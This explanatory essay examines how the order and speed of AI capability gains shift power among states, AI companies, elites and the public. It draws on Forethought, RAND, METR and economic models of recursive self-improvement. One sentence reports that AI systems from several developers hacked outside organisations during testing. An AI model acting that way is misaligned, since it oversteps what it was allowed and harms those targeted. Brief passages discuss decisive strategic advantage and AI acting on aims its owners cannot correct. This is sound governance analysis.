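# How the order and speed of AI progress affect who gains power

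## How the order and speed of AI progress bear on power

AI systems gain abilities unevenly, and one ability may arrive years before another. The company or government that has an ability first may keep it to itself for a week or for years. Whoever has it early can use it while everyone else is still adjusting. The order in which abilities arrive, and how fast they arrive and spread, therefore affect which states, companies and groups gain power. AI governance, the field that studies the laws, institutions and politics around AI, covers this question.

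Suppose AI will eventually both find and fix security flaws in software far faster than human engineers can. Which ability arrives first affects how much power attackers gain. If the flaw-finder comes first, a spy agency or criminal gang that has it can collect ways into banks, power grids and ministries while the owners of those systems still write repairs by hand. If the fixer comes first, the owners can start by clearing the backlog of flaws they already know about. When the flaw-finder then arrives, each new flaw stays open for hours instead of months, so an attacker gains little by finding it.

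Real cases are less clear-cut, since a software company can also use a flaw-finder on its own products. But the contrast illustrates the argument of *Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The paper argues that the order in which developers build capabilities may matter as much as which ones they build. It also points out that no law of computer science or economics makes defence keep pace with offence.

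### Power and who can hold it

Power here means the ability to get one's way through wealth, force, information or office. Information includes both knowing what others don't know and shaping what they believe. Office means a position whose holder others obey, such as president or chief executive. Power is mostly relative, so a capability that every army gets at the same time may leave none of them stronger against the others. But if every government had cheap surveillance, each would gain power over its own citizens.

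The actors who could gain or lose power are states, AI companies, small groups inside either, the wider public and, possibly, AI systems themselves. States have armies, courts and taxes. AI companies usually hold a new capability before any government does. The public has votes, labour and spending, but these give it less influence if leaders come to need people less. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists such a shift among the catastrophic risks of advanced AI: lie detection, autonomous weapons and constant surveillance could move control from publics towards elites, "especially leaders".

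Analysts easily credit a whole country or company with power that only a few of its members hold. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes his distinction between the people who work on an AI project and the people who control it. She adds that the people who run the project may not direct the AI it produces. A company might sell copies of its AI to thousands of organisations, each using its copy for its own ends. AI could then do more than all human workers combined without any AI system or its maker ruling anything. AI systems would count as an actor in their own right only if they acted on aims that their owners had not given them and could not correct.

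### Arrival, deployment and large-scale effect

"AI can now do this" may describe a prototype in one laboratory or a tool in every office. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, separate three stages:

| Stage | Sarma and colleagues' term | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Capability existence | A system with the capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it |
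| Deployment | Operational deployment | People use the capability in real products or work |
| Large-scale effect | Societal transformation onset | The capability measurably changes productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states |

The lags between the stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues contrast this with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But that figure measures only the time from launch to use, so it does not show that the lag between adoption and economic effect has shrunk. That lag might still shrink if AI systems become capable enough to help with their own deployment.

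Forecasters can seem to disagree when they are predicting different stages of AI progress. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave 2047 as their median date for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year difference comes from how the questions were worded, and forecasters have since moved their dates much closer. But a forecast is of little use for studying power unless it is clear which stage it refers to.

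Different forms of power also begin at different stages. A security advantage can start at arrival, because a single working copy may be enough to break into a rival's networks. Most profit comes only with deployment, and changes in wages and tax revenue come later still. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to tie security measures to what AI systems can do, and to adjust labour and education policy in response to observed economic change. They also warn that dangerous abilities in hacking or biology may come before AGI, however it is defined. Arrival is the hardest stage for outsiders to observe, because tests measure broad skills less reliably than narrow ones and a developer may have legal or strategic reasons to keep a system in-house.

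### Three gaps that speed can widen or close

The order in which AI capabilities arrive matters only if there is time between them, when the world has one but not the next. Dafoe raises this issue at the start of his agenda because work on the sequence of transformative capabilities would be largely wasted if most of them arrived together in a sudden burst of progress. He notes that technical progress has tended to be gradual, piecemeal and uneven, and that if this holds for AI, some transformative capabilities should arrive far ahead of others.

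A lead is the gap between one actor and another, measured in calendar months or in capability. When progress speeds up, the same lead in months becomes a larger lead in capability. If a company is six months ahead of its rival, its systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's when capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month. The exclusive window for a particular capability is the time between when the first holder gets it and when rivals or the public do. Diffusion closes that window through imitation, release, theft or falling cost.

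The remaining gap is between a capability and society's response to it: the laws, defences, training and habits that people need to live with it. When this gap grows too wide, it causes transition turbulence, the disruption that follows when AI-driven change happens faster than institutions can adapt. One way to narrow the gap is to slow the technology. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published a widely read scenario of AI disaster in 2025, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. IFP would rather speed up the response. It argues in its essay that early evidence from tests and from AI companies' internal use can give governments an "adaptation buffer", a period in which to build defences before a capability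 becomes widely available.

A policy that narrows one gap in power can widen another. If a company builds an AI that finds software flaws and keeps it to itself for a year, software owners have that year to make repairs before criminals get the AI. During that year, the company also has a power that nobody else has. Releasing the AI immediately would end the company's advantage, but it would also give owners no head start on criminals.

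### Empower, provoke, enable to manage

An early capability can empower its holder, provoke those who fear the holder, or enable someone to manage what comes next.

How much power added AI skill brings depends on the domain. *Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 post from the ACS research group, lists AI research, persuasion, human coordination and long-term strategic planning among the domains where it could bring large increases in power. Cybersecurity, military strategy and chip design are further candidates. The group notes that people tend to treat their own field as the decisive one. Researchers readily see how automated research would transform persuasion, but automated persuasion could also transform research by making some lines of work unpopular and steering money and talent elsewhere. Small actors could gain power too. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear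 that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would let rogue actors cause catastrophes that are now beyond them.

AI progress can provoke conflict before it arrives, because a state that expects to be much weaker next year than it is today has a reason to act now, by attack, sabotage or other coercion. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. If Russia hears that America will have the bomb next year, it can surrender or gamble on destroying the programme, and an America that already has the bomb faces a similar temptation before Russia catches up. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a strike in the late 1940s, but the United States did not launch one, so this incentive does not determine what governments will do.

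The pressure is greater where attacking takes fewer resources than defending. Dafoe calls a technology defence-biased if attacking takes relatively more resources than defending for a given goal, and he expects such technology to make a world of several powers more stable. He also thinks that merely perceiving military or economic potential could lead governments to take over AI development and start a heavily funded race. Hendrycks and colleagues think the same kind of sudden shift raises the risk of war between great powers.

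A capability enables management when it helps people see what is coming, agree on what to do, or protect themselves. Dafoe asks how likely it is that "wisdom AI", systems that give good advice, will arrive before AI that makes a decisive cyber first strike possible. He suggests that AI might also monitor compliance with agreements without exposing the parties' secrets, which could let rivals make deals they otherwise wouldn't trust. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends building tools for finding out what is true, striking deals and making decisions. It recommends getting them into wide use before an intelligence explosion, in which AI improving AI makes capability grow very rapidly. But Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) warns that AI built into information platforms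 could mislead users instead of informing them, which would give power to whoever controls the platforms without improving management.

One capability can have all three effects. An AI system that reads satellite images and intercepted signals far better than any human analyst would let a state track a rival's mobile missile launchers. The rival, whose deterrent depends on hiding those launchers, might fear a first strike and consider sabotage. But the same system could also count launchers under an arms treaty that neither side could previously check. The outcome depends heavily on whether both sides have the system and how long one side has it alone.

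### How the question took shape

Bostrom wrote about the order of technologies in 2002, when he introduced the term "differential technological development" for the idea of speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones (Nielsen, 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*).

*Superintelligence* (2014) turned attention to speed. Bostrom classified takeoffs, the transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence, by how long they last. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group as Grace's guide, lists his three categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The faster the takeoff, the further a leading project pulls away from one that started just behind it, and the more likely it is to gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead large enough to let the project dominate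 the world completely.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued the opposite in a contribution to Grace's guide. He wrote that new technologies usually diffuse because a small group does further research more slowly than the rest of the world and generally earns more by selling its technology than by hoarding it. In his example, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Budgets have since grown. Sarma and colleagues report that companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. A company spending $75 billion would need a roughly 130-fold jump to match the output in Christiano's example. That is still an enormous jump, and his argument about diffusion doesn't depend on the size of the budget.

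Bostrom's chapter focused on whether a single project could dictate the future. Dafoe's 2018 agenda covered a wider range of actors, including governments, firms and publics, and a wider range of issues, including war, repression, inequality and trade. It also directly addressed the order in which transformative capabilities might come.

More recent writers have dropped the assumption of a single AI transition. *Cyborg Periods* describes how each domain might move from a human period to a "cyborg period", in which people working with AI outperform either alone, and then to an AI period, in which the human contribution is negligible. A comment under the post suggests identifying a domain's period by asking how best to split $1,000 for a project between human labour and AI. In a human period all of it goes to people, and in an AI period all of it goes to AI. The post argues that domains will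 reach these periods at different times, and that the world will look very different depending on which domains get there first. For instance, if AI automates coordination before it automates AI research, people might agree on limits to AI's power while those limits can still hold.

In the paper that recommends early decision tools, Forethought rejects the view that everything depends on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In a later essay, it compares three example paths, one led by a sudden intelligence explosion, one by an economic boom, and one by better ways of finding information and making decisions. It argues that the best preparation differs between them. These arguments rest on imagined cases, and Forethought says it is more confident that the order matters than about what the order will be.

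### The questions to answer, in order

The questions below can help an analyst judge who would gain power from a given course of AI progress. Each draws on the answers before it, but a later answer can also change an earlier one. For example, an analyst who expects a rival to sabotage the leader's data centres has to estimate the lead again, because the sabotage would change its size.

1. Which capabilities will arrive first, and how long will the world wait for the next ones?
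2. How fast is progress, and how far ahead are the leaders, in months and in capability?
3. Will the lead turn into lasting dominance, or will diffusion wear it away?
4. Inside the leading country or company, who controls the capability, and could a few people use it to take control of the rest?
5. How much disruption can institutions absorb while all this happens?
6. How will rivals respond to a loss of power that they expect but have not yet suffered?
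7. Do the answers still fit together when people combine them in a scenario and play it through?
8. Which measures could change the order, the speed or the access, and who would gain from each measure?

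## Working out which capabilities arrive first

An analyst can learn more about who gains power on the way to AGI from a dated list of capabilities than from a single date for AGI. Each entry consists of one capability, a task that would prove it, a stage (arrival, deployment or large-scale effect), a range of years and a likely first holder. "AI can do office work" is too vague. A usable entry might read: "Between 2027 and 2029, a company first deploys an AI system that keeps a 200-person firm's accounts for a year, for less than a bookkeeper's salary, and an outside auditor accepts the result."

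Each entry also needs a success rate. An AI that makes a major scientific discovery in one attempt out of fifty could transform a field, but an AI bookkeeper that succeeds that rarely is useless. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, don't by themselves establish the success rate a task requires. A higher score usually means a better system, according to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. But a small increase in score can reflect a huge change in what the system can do, or almost no change.

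### From human work to AI alone

A field's cyborg period begins when human-AI teams overtake unaided people and ends when AI alone does as well as the team. Chess and go have completed theirs, while global supply chains have been in one for decades. In 2023 the ACS research group placed programming, trading and visual art in the cyborg period too, and company leadership before it. A field can pass through the period quickly, skip it or never leave it.

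A human can make a team worse, even though the team can ignore bad advice. If a person's advice is worse than the AI's in 99.9% of cases, listening to it does more harm than good unless the team can recognise the other 0.1%.

People have the most influence over what comes next during the middle period, when they can do more than before and still make the decisions. ACS describes three trajectories through this period. In two of them, people automate coordination faster than AI research, which might let a coalition grow strong enough to enforce safety limits on everyone else. That would empower the coalition's members and leave outsiders with little say. In the third, a company automates AI research first and builds stronger systems while governments still negotiate at human speed. ACS also imagines AI transforming AI research and cultural evolution (how ideas spread and change in a society)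 before other fields. More powerful ideologies might then push governments to nationalise AI companies, or convince people that handing power to AI is virtuous.

AI research is now in a cyborg period. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI's research staff get 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, and researchers at the 90th percentile use more than $7,000 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. Judged by how best to split a budget between people and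 AI, the field looks close to its AI period. But the newsletter The Rundown AI reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, so a field can spend heavily on AI well before the AI can work independently.

### Three paths and who gains on each

Forethought's December 2025 article considers whole sequences of AI progress rather than single fields. Its three paths are hypothetical, but they lead to very different distributions of power. The newsletter version, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, notes that real changes will overlap and build up gradually, so any list of dates is a simplification.

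In a silent intelligence explosion, AI changes the world only modestly until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. Superintelligence then arrives while today's institutions are still in place. The developer, or whichever officials or executives control it, gains the most. Rival states have reason to attack or sabotage the project, but they may learn of it too late and act on rumour. Only a few insiders can manage the next step. Forethought therefore suggests preparing to automate safety research, and perhaps preparing a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period. Most other preparation could wait, because superintelligent systems could help with it.

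The turbocharged economy starts with AI systems that carry out longer and longer tasks across many industries. Research speeds up but still needs people, and the intelligence explosion comes later. Owners of AI companies and computing power grow very rich while many workers lose their jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes how this could turn into political power as human labour loses value and small groups gain large AI workforces. These changes would provoke workers and voters, as well as states that can see from published growth figures that they are falling behind.

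Governments on this path have more time to manage the change and face more public pressure to do so, but they may still fail to keep up with industry. Forethought recommends contingency plans for that case, including ways to stop private groups from taking over governments. It also recommends legal rules for AI agents of roughly human ability.

On the remaining path, "epistemics first" (epistemic means "to do with knowledge"), AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. It works in the background, as a search engine's ranking does. People who use the right systems understand the strategic situation better than anyone can today, and the owners of those systems influence what everyone else believes. Regimes that depend on secrecy or public ignorance are the most threatened. Large groups could deliberate and strike deals that are now too complicated, so far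 more people could help manage the next step. Plans that rely on today's ways of reaching decisions would lose much of their value.

### Estimating the order

Forethought lists five factors for estimating which change comes first. They are easiest to follow when applied to two examples, such as an AI that reliably forecasts political events and a robot that can do general building work.

1. **Technical requirements.** The forecaster needs skill with language, a way to search for evidence and good calibration. The robot needs cheap, dexterous hands and reliable control on sites it has never seen.
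2. **Attention and investment.** Manufacturers and armies will pay heavily for robots. Forecasting has fewer rich buyers, so this factor favours the robot.
3. **Time to transformation.** A forecaster can reach millions of people through apps they already use, while someone has to manufacture each robot.
4. **Comparison.** The existence of one technology can be evidence about another. A robot that plans a whole building job has to predict the results of its actions, so good prediction software would probably exist before it. A good forecaster tells us much less about robots.
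5. **Deliberate effort.** Funders and governments could push either one forward.

The forecaster probably comes first, despite the money invested in robots. Time to transformation is the easiest factor to get wrong. For example, Forethought quotes an optimistic 1991 paper on hypertext, the linked text that became the basis of the web. Even that paper said that reaching as many users as the telephone or television might take "a long time, perhaps never".

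The table below applies the same kind of reasoning to six capabilities. The first holder is whoever is likely to have a working system when the capability arrives. They may not be the one who profits most from it later.

| Capability | What it needs | Likely first holder | Whom it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Coding agents, computing power for experiments, judgement about which ideas to pursue | Leading AI companies | Rival companies, and states without large data centres |
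| Hacking and code-breaking | Skill in programming and mathematics, and software or ciphers to test against | Leading AI companies, then intelligence agencies | Owners of systems that are slow to repair, and anyone who relies on secret communication |
| Forecasting and coordination tools | Good data, a record of accuracy that users can check, trust between the parties | AI companies and governments | Actors who profit from others' confusion or division, or the public if only a government has the tools |
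| Persuasion | A large audience, and data on how people respond | Chatbot and social media companies | Voters, and rivals who cannot reach the same audience |
| Robots and autonomous weapons | Factories, physical testing, reliable control in unfamiliar places | Manufacturers and armies in industrial states | Poorly equipped armies, manual workers, and soldiers who could otherwise refuse orders |
| General office work | Reliability over long tasks, access to an employer's data, permission to act | AI companies, then large employers | Office workers, and governments that depend on taxing their wages |

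AI companies often seem likely to gain a new capability first because they can use a new model internally before anyone else has it. Their advantage is weakest in robotics, where factories matter as much as software. For office work, the number and quality of agents that each user can afford may matter more than who had the first one. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that unequal access to AI agents could deepen existing divides, but that agents could also reduce them under the right conditions. A small firm that rents good agents cheaply might compete with a large one for the first time.

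### The order observed by December 2026

Skill at mathematics, programming and finding security flaws came early, mainly because a computer can check the results. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. A proof checker or a software test can mark each attempt within seconds, and it is quickly clear whether an attempted break-in worked. There is no such test for choosing a new research direction, and months may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

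In 2025, OpenAI models reached gold-medal standard at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* reported that in December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style science questions but 25% on open-ended research tasks. By August 2026, an OpenAI system had produced new mathematics, with proofs that others could check. Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) discusses that result alongside the summer's disclosures that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside organisations during testing.

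AI has also improved quickly at routine work with a clear end point. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details.

Agents did much worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI use and further computing power. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers earned clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out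 of 6. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. A second model, running in different software, repeated almost all of these failures on one of the questions.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. But a later, broader study found a similar pattern. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some tasks, but when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Models also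 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Robots trail partly because each real attempt takes time and can break something. Simulators reduce both problems, but they leave out much of what makes a real kitchen or battlefield difficult. Even a very capable robot has to be manufactured in large numbers before it changes a war or an economy.

How long the harder capabilities will trail is disputed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that AI can be worse at open-ended tasks without improving slowly at them. He expects the harder tasks to trail by only a couple of years, since skills learned on checkable tasks carry over and most work is at least partly checkable. Some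 evidence favours his view. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making AI research decisions, models from 2025 won 50% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64%.

Choosing well at a single decision point is still much easier than running a six-day project. The evidence so far shows that AI trails at open-ended work, but not that the gap is permanent. How long the gap lasts matters a lot for who holds power. If Todd is right, the holders of mathematical and hacking abilities have perhaps two years before AI can also do the surrounding strategic work, whereas if Kapoor and colleagues are right, people with good judgement will keep their bargaining power for much longer.

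### Narrow and broad capabilities

Economists have begun to model this unevenness. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate narrow capabilities, which help improve AI's own algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output in the wider economy. They ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company can train an equally capable system with half the computing power. Let Ȧ be the rate at which A improves, and C₁ narrow capability. An elasticity, written ε, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration in A sustains itself if

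ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) > 1

The first term covers the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. The second covers the loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, which in turn helps it find better algorithms. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency directly raises the rate of improvement by 0.3%. Suppose it also raises narrow capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in narrow capability raises the rate of improvement by another 0.4%. The total is 0.3 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1, which is enough.

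The condition does not require broad capability, so an AI company could speed up its own research dramatically while offices, hospitals and building sites changed little. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They add that narrow progress could spill over into broad capabilities. For example, a narrow system might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

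The acceleration could also stall. Suppose training a system involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Cutting that process's use to 5 units lowers the total from 100 to 55, and eliminating it lowers the total only to 50. Efficiency can't more than double until AI or people improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a "growth spurt". A company may therefore pull sharply ahead and then wait at the next bottleneck while its rivals catch up. The list should name that bottleneck as a separate capability.

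### The case for planning only for a sudden explosion

If superintelligence matters far more than anything that comes before it, a planner might ignore the earlier steps. Forethought thinks the best case for this rests on two beliefs. One is that progress towards AGI will be too fast or abrupt for other AI technologies to develop and spread first. The other is that preparation matters most in that situation, because the stakes are extreme, few others are paying attention and the world will still look familiar.

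AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* supports the first belief. It predicts a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, ending in models so capable that arguments about what AI can't do become irrelevant. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

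Forethought answers that technology rarely advances in large jumps, and that existing systems seem close to powering major changes. It adds that adoption can be quick, as about a billion people used chatbots at least weekly by late 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch. On the second belief, it accepts that each person's work counts for more in a neglected area, but finds many of the proposed measures for a sudden explosion underwhelming, which it calls a subjective judgement. It also points out that only people alive before the first transformation can prepare for it, while more workers, and perhaps automated researchers, will be available to deal with later ones.

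The events of 2026 have weakened the strongest version of the case, in which AI changes little before the explosion, because AI has already changed mathematics, programming and hacking. But the model of narrow capabilities makes a partly silent path more plausible, since the research loop could speed up while most of the economy stays the same. A planner could reasonably give that path extra weight without planning only for it.

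### Who gets the decision tools first

Forethought would like forecasting and coordination tools to come early. When Lizka announced Forethought's article on the subject on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that governments would probably get such tools before the public did. A government with authoritarian leanings could use its better strategic insight to make its power permanent. It would not need to mislead anyone, and the public might never learn that the tools existed.

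Lizka agreed that access and adoption matter as well as design. Another reply suggested that if enough people had the tools, they could use them to limit misuse. Checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than writing a good proposal, which helps defenders. That advantage shrinks if the government acts secretly, disguises its aims or has far more computing power.

Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, is more hopeful. She argues in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* that if people correctly understood their own interests, a leader who wanted to seize power would struggle to win a referendum or a legislative majority. She concedes that a strong enough executive could present the seizure as an accomplished fact.

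The objection is stronger for some tools than for others. An AI system for inspecting weapons, one of the examples in Forethought's *AI for civilizational sanity*, is useful mainly when both sides of an agreement trust it, whereas a forecasting system helps its owner even if nobody else has one. Forecasting can therefore become dangerous as soon as the first system exists, while most of the public benefit comes only after the tools spread. An analyst should give forecasting tools two entries, one for when the first government has them and one for when the public uses them widely, and pay close attention to the years between.

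### How a wrong ordering shows itself

Some forecasting errors come from confusing benchmark performance with readiness for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks that AI can complete with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Someone who used the benchmarks to forecast deployment would expect AI to take over long projects too soon, even if they correctly predicted the order in which capabilities arrive.

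Each of Forethought's paths should also have different observable effects. On the silent path, AI companies' own use of AI grows much faster than its effect elsewhere. In a turbocharged economy, productivity, wages and employment change before the intelligence explosion begins. If epistemics comes first, officials and negotiators start to change their decisions because of AI forecasts with a proven record. Cunningham and colleagues report two figures that fit the silent path better than the turbocharged economy. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. However, the survey covers only past effects, so it would miss a boom that has just begun.

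An unexpected success can overturn a list of expected capabilities faster than a missed date can. If the next agents to take the test by Kirgis and colleagues wrote papers that the original authors would accept, open-ended research would have arrived ahead of many forecasts. The analyst would then have to move up the dates for every capability on the list that depends on better research, including robot software. The dates for building factories would change much less.

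## Measuring the speed of progress and the lead of those in front

How long the first holder of a capability will have it alone, and how much that holder can do in that time, depend on how fast the leader is moving and how far behind the others are. An analyst can't work this out from a dated list of capabilities alone. AI companies rarely share data on the leader's speed or the size of its lead, but several did in the autumn of 2026, and the results support different conclusions.

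### How a faster pace stretches a lead

Suppose company B is six months behind company A and both improve at the same pace. Company A then builds a system that doubles the speed of its research. Six months later, company B builds a system that does the same for its own research. In the table, one unit is the progress that either company made in a month before its research sped up, and zero is the level at which research speeds up.

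| Months since A sped up | A's level | B's level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | −3 | 9 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 12 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

A's lead is still six months in calendar time, since six months from now B will be able to do whatever A can do today. But A is now ahead by twelve months of progress at the old pace, up from six. This gap widens only while A alone has the faster research, and it stays wide after B reaches the same speed.

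As long as B follows A's path with a fixed delay, the gap in capability equals the delay multiplied by A's average pace during that delay. If A doubled its pace again, the gap would grow to 24 months of progress at the old pace. If A instead hit a bottleneck and slowed to half the old pace, the gap would shrink to three months' worth, even with no extra effort from B.

The delay may change, though. Company B might have fewer chips and so get less out of an equally good system, which would make its calendar lag grow too. Or it might shorten the lag by copying A's methods and skipping some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect that if progress accelerates rapidly, even small differences in technical skill between AI companies could become large differences in power. RAND has modelled whether such a lead then widens or closes.

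### When progress can feed itself

In the example, research speeds up once. The gap would grow much more if the acceleration were self-sustaining, meaning that progress kept speeding up without more staff or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the stricter case in which capability would become infinite within a finite time.

To test for self-sustaining acceleration with real data, they rearrange their condition into a product of three elasticities:

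return to research × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Here R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments. C is AI capability, and A is algorithmic efficiency. The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%, and it equals ε(Ȧ, R) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ, A)).

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.

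For the last term, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Data on past models give an elasticity of about 6.5, which means that each doubling of the computing power used in training has been associated with a gain of about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount.

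There is almost no direct evidence for the middle term, the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, so the paper calculates how large it would have to be for the loop to just sustain itself. Since 1 × 0.154 × 6.5 is about 1, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. That increase eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds one more point to the index.

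They then compare this threshold with the speedup AI seems to have given engineers. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside its first coding agent, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in the spring of 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% a point. The product of the three terms is then about 0.56, so each point of progress leads to little more than half a point of further progress.

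A loop of that strength can still speed up progress a good deal. If staff and computing power keep growing at their old rates, the same model implies that algorithmic progress would settle at a steady speed at least 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times what it would be without the loop. So a doubling of a company's pace is not evidence that its acceleration sustains itself.

The 9% is probably too high as an average for those 16 points, because engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and their labour is only one part of research. But recent points have probably added more than earlier ones, so the current figure could be higher than the average.

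The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the observed 9%. But research effort may have grown faster than they assume, because AI companies now run so many coding agents. If effort grew tenfold a year while efficiency only tripled, the threshold would rise to about 32%. It is therefore worth checking which growth rates went into the result before quoting it.

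### Anthropic's faster pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came two months later, provides the most detailed evidence on a single company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

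METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

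When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. A company that is catching up can also double its own pace while the industry's frontier moves only somewhat faster. Judging a race between companies requires the company's own rate, while judging how long society has to adapt requires the rate for the industry's frontier.

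METR's staff attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but called this judgement very uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders can compare the speed-up with public scores, but they mostly have to trust the explanation of its cause.

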